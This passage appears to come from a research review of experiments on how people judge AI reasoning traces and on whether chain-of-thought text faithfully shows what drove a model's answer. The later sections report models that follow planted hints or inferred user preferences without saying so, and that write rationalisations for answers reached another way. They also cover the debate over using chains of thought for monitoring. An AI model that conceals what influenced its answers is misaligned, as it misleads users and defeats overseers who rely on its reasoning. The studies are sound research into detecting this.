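Even these estimates are optimistic, because the judgements were not independent. Each person made eight, and half of all judgements were about the same four problems. An experiment would need roughly 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain in d' of 0.41.

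The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare the other groups only with the two-sided group, so none compares the trace with the bare answer. The trace and two-sided groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.93), in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) or in acceptance of right ones (p = 0.07).

The two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.032 for this difference, which would make it statistically significant, but also a 95% confidence interval of −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The p-value comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. Allowing for differences between people would normally make the result less certain, so the lower p-value is hard to explain and it would be unwise to put much weight on it.

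### Readers who knew the subject

Palod and colleagues also split the judgements by what people had said about each problem before they saw R1's answer. The table shows the share of correct judgements:

| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Trace summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
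| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Among people who did not know the answer, those shown a trace did 12 to 14 points better than those shown only the answer. Among people who said they knew it, those shown a trace did 16 points worse. This second result is very uncertain because it may rest on very few judgements. A score of 63.6% would be 7 correct out of 11, and 61.5% would be 8 out of 13. If the drop is real, one possible explanation is that knowledgeable readers abandoned sound judgements after reading a long trace.

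The researchers conclude that people with partial knowledge are the most susceptible to a short summary. That group judged less accurately with the summary (51.8%) than with any of the other texts, but more accurately than with the answer alone (47.4%).

### Readers who found the text helpful

After each problem, participants who had seen a trace, summary or explanation answered yes or no to the question "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" They said yes for 56.5% of traces, 64.0% of summaries, 72.4% of two-sided explanations and 83.0% of post-hoc explanations. Traces scored lowest, although they were the only texts that came from the process that had produced R1's answers. DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations without access to how R1 had reached its answers.

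The paper's percentages also make it possible to work out how often people found the text helpful when the answer was right and when it was wrong:

| What participants saw | Helpful, when the answer was right | Helpful, when the answer was wrong | Answers accepted, if helpful | Answers accepted, if unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 86.7% | 35.6% |
| Trace summary | 66% | 62% | 77.3% | 25.0% |
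| Post-hoc explanation | 84% | 82% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% | 59.7% | 50.9% |

People found post-hoc explanations of wrong answers almost as helpful as explanations of right ones. This is similar to the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which participants rated justifications for right and wrong answers equally. The gap between right and wrong answers was larger for traces, at 11 points, which might mean that a failed attempt at a problem looks worse in the raw text than in a polished account. But with 100 judgements in each column, the gap could be due to chance.

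When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, a d' (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of 0.20. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% and 22%, a d' of 0.82. Palod and colleagues take this to mean that people get worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations become more convincing. On this view, a confusing trace protects readers by making them suspicious.

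Participants judged the answer before they rated the text, which weakens this interpretation. Someone who had just rejected an answer had little reason to call the reasoning behind it helpful, so the decision may have shaped the rating. The same doubt applies to *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), in which physicians evaluated OpenAI's o3. They ranked o3's final output first in 57.7% of the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, but in only one of the 50 cases where they rejected the reasoning as circular or hallucinated. Either judgment may have influenced the other. The physicians presumably read a summary of o3's reasoning, not its raw trace.

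### Reasoning and knowledge that the model lacks

In many real decisions, the user knows something the model doesn't. A doctor, for example, has seen the patient, while the model has only the notes. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge. In their preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers.

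Each fictional candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who should be hired. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions to learn the pattern. For each new candidate, they made a decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but did not find out which were correct.

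In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model did not see it. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, a second saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs, each with a different reason for the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
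|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the model, rounds 1–20 | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model, rounds 21–40 | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two phases (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants agreed with the model less often once they had information the model lacked, and their accuracy rose in every group. But participants who saw reasoning adjusted less. In the second phase, they agreed with the model about 4 percentage points more often than those who saw none (p < 0.001), and their accuracy improved less, whether the reasoning was brief (p = 0.042) or extensive (p = 0.002).

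Chen and colleagues call the higher agreement "trust", although they measured behaviour. They conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. It probably did to some extent, but less than the smaller gain in accuracy between the two phases suggests. The paper reports that seeing the reasoning had already made people modestly more accurate in the first phase, when the model was usually the better judge, so they had less room to improve.

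Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident, but in this study three paragraphs raised agreement no more than one did. The agreement rates also combine right and wrong recommendations, so we can't use them to calculate sensitivity (d') or response bias (c).

The text in this experiment was further from a raw trace than the paper's title suggests. Chen and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which could help people judge it. But they had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning, with instructions to give three reasons for the final decision in the first person, as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they also ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". One rewrite begins, "When I look at our past hiring decisions, I notice a clear case". They used rewrites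 because the original was too long to read 40 times, but the rewrites left out the signs of doubt that were supposed to help. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a one-sided summary written in the style of a trace. Some products also show summaries, though their developers don't necessarily instruct the summarizer to argue for the answer.

### Reasoning traces and overconfidence

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) measured how well people solved problems with a chatbot and how well they thought they had done. The 559 participants answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the law school admission test. They had to consult the chatbot at least once per question and could keep chatting with it. The researchers chose five questions that the models behind the chatbot answered correctly and five that they got wrong, so anyone who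 copied the chatbot's answers would score about 5.

One group saw only answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, and a second saw its answers with a summary of its reasoning. A third group saw a full reasoning trace from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, because GPT-5's traces are hidden. This group had to read the trace first, then press a button if they wanted to see the final answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary |
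|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Comparing the summary with the answer alone is cleaner, because the same model produced both. The summary made no significant difference to scores, but people trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more when they saw the summary.

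People who saw the full trace scored 0.72 points lower than those who saw only the answer, a medium-sized and clearly significant difference. They did only slightly better than they would have by copying the model's answers. Factors other than the trace might explain the gap. The trace group used a different model, whose replies to follow-up questions may have been less useful, and saw the reasoning and answer in a different order. They also rated the reasoning after each question, which the answer-only group didn't do. Fernandes and colleagues specify that the fall in performance occurred with an open model that produces long traces.

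People also overestimated their scores most when they saw the full trace. They scored lower with the trace but estimated their scores at 7.91, compared with 7.92 without it, and their confidence in individual answers did not differ significantly. The paper describes the larger overestimate as inflated confidence, but it came from a drop in scores that people didn't notice. None of the three displays helped people tell which of their own answers were right. The AUC, which measures how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.59 with the answer only, 0.56 with the full trace and 0.59 with the summary, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

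Fernandes and colleagues tested whether trust or enjoyment explained the overestimation. When they considered both together, only enjoyment predicted it. They suggest that people mistook a smooth, pleasant exchange for a sign that they had done well. But participants gave all these ratings at the end, so believing they had done well may have led them to report more enjoyment.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (r = 0.18).

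In comments about the full trace, about 35% of participants described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, and one said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the trace as a guide through the problem. Only 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. The remaining 10% found the trace a burden, and some of them asked the chatbot for a shorter version. With the summary, 29% compared it with their own answer and 28% relied mainly on the chatbot.

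### Why the results differ

| | Exam problems | Hiring | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Palod and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Fernandes and colleagues |
| Model that reasoned | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-20b for traces, GPT-5 for summaries |
| People in each group | about 25 | about 250 | about 185 |
| Raw trace shown | Yes | No, only rewritten versions | Yes |
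| Could people do the task without the model? | Mostly not | Yes, and better than the model once they knew the personality scores | Partly |
| Effect of the reasoning on decisions | More right answers accepted, no change for wrong ones | More agreement, smaller gain from private knowledge | Lower scores with the trace, no change with the summary |

Readers' knowledge may explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that showing the reasoning helped slightly when the model's judgments were better than people's, and hindered people when their knowledge was greater than the model's. In the law-school experiment, the answer-only group outperformed the model, so following it more closely could make participants do worse. Similarly, among readers of R1's traces, only those who already knew the answer seemed to do worse.

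Half of R1's answers were wrong, so accepting more of them indiscriminately can't explain the gain in accuracy among the other readers of its traces. If that gain is real, they must have found something in the traces that separated right answers from wrong ones. It may have been visible confusion or a calculation they could check, but the experiment didn't record what they looked at.

Finding signs of error in a long reasoning trace is hard. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people diagnose errors in chains of thought, many participants found the chains too long, repetitive and poorly structured. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. One participant started with the plan, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Some searched the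 web to check individual steps, which ordinary users can do but participants in experiments often can't.

Polished arguments may give users fewer clues than raw traces do about whether an answer is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but much of the increase came from wrong predictions, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody in the experiment saw a raw trace. With R1's traces, by contrast, the whole increase came from right answers.

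A trace might also persuade people simply because it resembles human thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a trace makes a model look like something people could defer to, though they accept that people will defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do.

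## Does it matter how the reasoning is presented?

Developers who show a model's reasoning also have to choose its timing, wording and layout. A new layout might help readers find mistakes, or it might only make the reasoning look better organised. To find out which, researchers have to measure how many errors people find as well as which display they prefer.

### Timing and certainty

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check facts with a chatbot's help. Participants typed a question the researchers supplied, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the chatbot gave a yes-or-no answer with step-by-step reasoning. One group saw the reasoning with the answer, a second saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to open it.

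Each person went through six questions, which covered every combination of two other factors. The reasoning was either correct or contained a planted flaw, and it ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. These are the average results:

| | Accepted the answer | Confidence in the decision (1–7) | Trust in the information (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shown at once | 89% | 5.66 | 3.92 |
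| Reasoning shown after a delay | 95% | 5.60 | 3.91 |
| Reasoning shown on request | 88% | 5.59 | 4.03 |
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |

Correctness and certainty affected all three measures, while timing had no significant effect on any of them. But only about 23 people saw each timing, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The researchers also asked after every question whether the reasoning was correct and consistent with the answer. This gave the third group a reason to open the reasoning, which ordinary users might leave closed.

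The sentence about certainty changed acceptance by 12 points, while a flaw in the reasoning changed it by 8. The researchers had attached these sentences to correct and flawed reasoning alike, so they were no guide to whether the reasoning was correct. Steyvers and colleagues had also found that people were more confident when a model stated that it was sure. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, however, confident wording throughout the reasoning had no significant effect on agreement.

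The lower acceptance after flawed reasoning may not reflect good judgement. In the Miami example, both versions correctly answer "no", although the flawed one first places Miami in California and then says that it lies on the Atlantic. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake rejected a right answer. If the other questions followed the same pattern, as the description of the materials suggests, the experiment can't measure overreliance. The researchers also avoided specialised topics, so many participants probably knew some of the answers already.

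Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning did, but their design had no group without reasoning.

In their comments, participants said they used the reasoning to check the answer. One liked seeing the working because it showed "where the bad information was coming from". Participants asked for separate steps, clear statements of doubt, and a summary that they could expand into the full reasoning. The experiment did not test whether any of these features help people catch errors.

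### Six layouts of the same solution

Lim and colleagues did compare layouts. They recruited 50 students through announcements in university classes and showed them solutions by GPT-5. The researchers chose six formats that cover common ways of showing reasoning to users, and prompted the model to solve each problem in all six:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
- plain steps, which the model wrote when told to think step by step
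- several separate solutions, with a score for how far they agreed
- a plan, followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems, solved in order
- a template, meaning a general method for that type of problem, applied to the case in question

The problems involved school arithmetic, logic, or facts that readers had to combine from several texts. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. They produced 42 flawed versions from nine of these problems, each with one planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. Each participant saw one of the nine problems in all six formats, some sound and some flawed, and said which step, if any, was wrong.

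In the table, "flagged" means that the reader marked a step as faulty or answered "I cannot determine". The column for located errors, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of all flawed solutions in which the reader chose the right step. The last column gives d', which measures how well readers told flawed solutions from sound ones.

| Format | Voted most helpful overall | Flawed solutions flagged | Planted errors located | Sound solutions flagged | d' |
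|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 96% | 58% | 13% | 2.9 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 92% | 88% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Several solutions | 0% | 93% | 65% | 13% | 2.7 |
| Plan and execution | 26% | 96% | 50% | 19% | 2.6 |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 92% | 73% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Template | 14% | 96% | 44% | 17% | 2.7 |

The paper concludes that plain steps better support error detection and localization, but its figures support only the claim about localization. Readers flagged at least 92% of the flawed solutions in every format, and the rate was slightly lower for plain steps than for the others. Plain steps produced the fewest false alarms, but the counts are small, with 2 in 26 solutions versus 5 in 24 for smaller problems. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two of these d' values by about 0.7, which is as large as the whole range in the table. The paper reports no significance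 tests.

The evidence that plain steps help readers locate errors is more convincing. Readers found the planted error in 21 of 24 flawed solutions with plain steps and in 12 of 24 with a plan, a difference of about three standard errors if the judgements were independent. They found it in 19 of 26 solutions divided into smaller problems, and the lead of plain steps over that format could be due to chance.

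That second comparison is also less fair. In the problems that required combining facts, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problem and template formats, because they could not cleanly change a fact in the other four. The flawed solutions in those two formats therefore included a type of task that the others lacked. This does not affect the comparison between plain steps and plans.

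Detection was probably so high because participants saw the same problem six times. Someone who had read a sound solution could use it to find the mistake in the next one, which chatbot users can't normally do. The solutions were also short, averaging 3.8 steps. Even readers who located the error often misunderstood it. Of the 21 who located it in plain steps, 10 identified its type correctly, and none of the 12 who located it in a plan did.

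In another part of the study, two in five readers of plans did not identify any point where the reasoning changed direction, even though a plan should make it easier to see how a solution is organised. Readers also showed little agreement on which step mattered most, whatever the format. Readers may have had trouble with plans because the same idea appears in both the plan and its execution, so a reader who notices a mistake has two places to point to. The study did not test this explanation.

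The gap between preference and performance is clearest for plans. They received the most votes for overall helpfulness, winning by 13 to 11, yet readers located only half of the errors in them. Participants chose plain steps, with 16 votes, as the format that made incorrect steps easiest to detect. The smaller-problems format came first for locating errors, with 13 votes to 10 for plain steps, and for encouraging critical evaluation, with 16 votes to 6. Participants were wrong about some formats, but they did not simply prefer whatever looked most structured.

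Lim and colleagues also warn that participants trusted the preferred formats highly but were not very willing to check them. However, participants gave these ratings to correct solutions, where trust was justified. Plain steps received the highest rating for reliance, 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for plans. To test for misplaced trust, participants would need to rate wrong answers in the same way.

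### Why long traces are hard to read

Raw reasoning traces are much longer than four steps. Annotators for *When the Chain Breaks* went through 13 traces sentence by sentence. The traces averaged 156 sentences, about 90 of which made a checkable claim. Traces take time to read, and the way models write them creates further difficulties.

Much of the text in a reasoning trace is repetition. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 a school problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The total, 72, takes two short calculations, but 65% of the steps in R1's trace checked or refined the solution. For a question that amounts to subtracting 1410 from 1422, the figure was 88%. One participant remarked that in all three of the study's problems, the model had found the solution before it began checking and refining.

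Repeated checks can make a reasoning trace look thorough, but the reader has to work out whether each one tests the answer in a new way or just restates it. People who read the raw text misjudged how much of it was checking by a median of 14.6 percentage points. Some doubted the answer more when they saw repeated checks and hesitation, even though the checks mostly reached the same result.

Self-correction causes a different problem, because a statement near the start of a trace may no longer hold by the end. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a 97-step trace in which a model solves an arithmetic puzzle digit by digit. The model borrows from the thousands column but fails to reduce the thousands digit. It later gets 10 for a single digit, which is impossible, and repeatedly goes back to adjust other digits. Some of the corrections work, but the final answer still depends on the original mistake.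 A reader has to keep track of which values the model has replaced and which later steps still use the old ones.

Self-correction is an ambiguous signal. Some participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment said they found it helpful when the AI corrected itself. But *When the Chain Breaks* reports that four of the nine users surveyed lost track of how premises led to conclusions. A single visible correction may be reassuring and easy to follow, while a long series can leave readers unsure which version to rely on.

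Traces also skip steps. In another example from the same paper, R1 had to find the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks in 1977 and state how many at-bats he had. It recalled some statistics with the remark "but I'm not sure", then later treated them as facts without checking them. It also collected information about another player, Roy White, but never compared him with the others. Someone who skips to the end sees a confident conclusion, with no sign of the earlier doubt or the missing comparison. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues overlooked missing steps more often than any other kind of flaw.

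### Interactive displays

Designers have tried to solve these problems by turning the text into something readers can explore. Readers generally like these designs, but there is less evidence that the designs help them find more errors.

The best evidence comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, who had people verify solutions to mathematical problems. They compared ordinary step-by-step text with interactive versions, including one that presents the solution as a graph:

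| | Ordinary text | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|
| Verification accuracy | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| Exact faulty step identified | 66.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time | 64.7 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

Accuracy can rise because people catch more errors or because they reject fewer sound solutions. People who used the graph were better at identifying the faulty step, which suggests that it helped them find errors and did not only make them more willing to approve sound solutions. They were also slightly faster, so the gain did not come from spending longer on each solution.

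People rated the graph highest for understanding and satisfaction too, so in this case the display they preferred was also the more useful one. This is consistent with the results for plans, because a plan adds text to read, while a graph can show which steps depend on which. The comparison changed both the layout and the interactivity, so it can't show which one helped. Mathematical solutions of this kind also divide into clear steps, and a graph may be less useful for a trace that digresses and returns to earlier steps.

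Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a tool that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide R1's reasoning trace into four phases and summarize each one: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. Readers see the phases as either a set of blocks or a timeline, and can click through to the original sentences. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each format.

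People scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 when summarizing the model's strategy with either display, compared with 1 with the raw text. They found the blocks significantly less demanding than the raw text, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the two displays to it. But they took about as long to complete the tasks as they did with the raw text.

The study provides little evidence about error detection, because nearly everyone judged the model's answer correctly in every condition: 17 of 18 people with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough for people to solve themselves, so they could probably have recognised the right answer without reading any reasoning.

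Some of the measured improvement also came directly from what ReTrace displayed. People estimated almost perfectly how much of the reasoning was checking because ReTrace showed them the figure, and they could base their descriptions of R1's strategy on Gemini's summaries. Like any summary of a trace, these could leave out a mistake. ReTrace does keep the original text available, but people have to choose to open it.

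ReasonDiag, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks*, looks for errors automatically. It uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each sentence in a trace depends on. The tool then checks factual claims against web searches and translates logical steps into formulas, so that a separate program can test whether each conclusion follows. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. This could help with the arithmetic puzzle, where one forgotten digit affected everything after it.

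ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. When GPT-5 was just asked to judge each sentence, it found fewer errors (66%), but more of its warnings were correct (43%). Almost half of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from wrongly flagging an early step and then flagging the steps that depended on it. The researchers accept more false alarms in exchange for finding more errors, arguing that checking a limited number of suspicious sentences is easier than searching the whole trace for missed errors.

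Whether users can dismiss the false alarms depends on the kind of error. Participants dealt quickly with factual claims when the tool showed them evidence from the web. Logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. One participant said finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Dense connections between steps also made the diagrams hard to read.

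Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. The paper concludes that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text alone, but nobody in the study did the tasks with plain text. Both traces contained real errors, so the study can't show whether the red marks would make people reject a right answer, which is a serious risk when more than two thirds of the warnings are false.

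The high ratings show that people felt the tool helped them find errors, but such impressions can be mistaken. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the format that most people chose as best for locating mistakes was also the one in which they most often reported mistakes that weren't there.

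## Does the displayed reasoning show how the model decided?

A reader who checks every step of a trace and finds no mistake knows that the argument is sound, but not whether the model reached its answer that way. This matters most when something the reader would object to influenced the answer, such as a remark by the user or a pattern in the wording of the question. Researchers rarely know what determined an ordinary answer, so they introduce an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

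### The hint test

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint towards another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. Keep only the questions on which the model now answers D.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought for those questions mention the professor.

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 150 chains of thought count as unfaithful because the hint changed the answer and the text gives other reasons.

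Some of those switches may have happened by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so researchers who run each version only once will wrongly attribute some switches to the hint. A high rate of mentioning the hint doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a text that mentions it may leave out other influences.

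### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete. They gave the models sample questions whose correct answer always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models then often picked that letter for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

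Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (not the team that ran the hiring experiment) tested reasoning models in 2025. Barez and colleagues report that in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In a study by Chua and Evans, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, which had no reasoning training. The difference between R1's two figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on the hints used and on how researchers count mentions.

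In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested a larger set of 11 models in December 2025, adding false hints to exam questions in 9,154 trials overall. In the 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions to think step by step, 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2, 7% for Claude Opus 4, 32% for R1, 43% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Leaving out a hint that had no influence doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. The paper's counts show that, without instructions to report hints, the models picked the hinted option without mentioning the hint in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%. Some of those answers may have been ordinary mistakes that the hint didn't cause.

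Mehta also detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "expert", and nobody checked the results by hand. When models were told to look for hints, the search found a mention in 68.2% of trials that contained no hint. Mehta treats these as false reports, but the search would also have matched a response such as "I see no hints", so the figure may be too high.

After each trial, Mehta asked whether the model had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies under ordinary instructions were yes. Mehta infers that the models had deliberately omitted the hints. But the question was leading, and the model could have found the hint by looking back at the conversation, so the reply doesn't show what influenced the first answer.

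For chatbot users, the most relevant hint is probably the one that mentions a user's opinion. In a smaller experiment with seven kinds of hint, models picked the wrong option most often with this one. When told in the question that a usually correct user believed the wrong option, they picked it 45.5% of the time. They mentioned this hint in 43.6% of trials.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked about matters of opinion, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. They planted information about the user's preferences either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that fetched, for example, the user's emails. This information was either a plain summary or raw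 material from which the model had to infer the preference.

When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, not just a mention of it. This was less common for all 15 models when the preference came through a tool than when the user stated it, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). It was also less common when the models had to infer the preference. If an assistant learns someone's politics by reading their email, its reasoning may therefore be less likely to show that it adapted its answers to those politics than if the person had stated their views.

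The pattern is more reliable than the individual rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the reasoning, and a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found higher rates for every model. Answers matched the planted preference between 43 and 58% of the time, but every question had two sides, so some answers would have matched without any influence.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw traces of their newest hosted models, so outside researchers can't repeat this test on those traces.

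### Deliberation after the answer is settled

The hint test compares the text with an influence that researchers have planted. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared it with the model's internal activity. They studied R1 and gpt-oss-120b, stopping at many points in each trace and predicting the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe predicted the answer from the model's internal activity.
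- The researchers cut the trace off and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, if any.

If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model's answer is already predictable while the text still reads as undecided.

This happened mostly on easier questions, which came from a general knowledge exam. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much less accurate and improved as the trace went on. The paper's measure of the mismatch is near zero when the text and the internal activity become more informative at the same rate. For R1, it was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable mismatch remained on the harder questions.

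In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began, and its confidence never changed. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Later steps in a trace can still correct an answer that the probe predicted early. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

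Changes of course in a trace are some evidence of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. These traces contained 2.0 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, which is a much stronger claim than a ratio of about two to one supports. They also found that the timing differed between models. On the easier questions, R1's reconsiderations tended to come after a shift in the probe's prediction, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come before it. A reader who sees "wait" in a trace therefore has a modest reason to think the answer was in doubt, but can't tell when the doubt arose or whether it was resolved.

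*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes of a model's internal activity predicted, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes performed as well as a monitoring model that read the whole reasoning trace.

### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues, who published a first version of their paper in 2025, argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone has verified it by other means. By their definition, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It need not describe every internal computation. They give three main ways in which chains of thought fall short:

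- The text may rationalise an answer that came from elsewhere. One model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, and analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get that value.
- The text may contain an error that the model corrects without comment. For instance, it might give the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct length, 13.
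- The model may use a shortcut that the text leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by means of stored patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits. (This was a post-hoc explanation, so it is weaker evidence about text written before an answer.)

They expect the problem to persist because a language model processes information along many paths at once, while text describes one thing after another. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% used methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text were unfaithful.

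The strongest reply is that displayed reasoning can be useful without being a complete account. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR recommends thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning than as a narrative about the model's reasoning. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, it has to do some of the work in the text, where a reader may be able to see it. The results on graduate-level science questions fit this argument, at least for R1.

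Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought can help with monitoring and may be more faithful on difficult tasks. The remaining disagreement is over whether the text a model needs to reach its answer also means what it appears to mean. The paper cites experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. These results suggest that writing more text can help a model even if the text doesn't describe the model's computation.

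Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. They argue that a text that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short account has to omit something. To test whether such text still influences the answer, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. They then measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

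indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the original reasoning)

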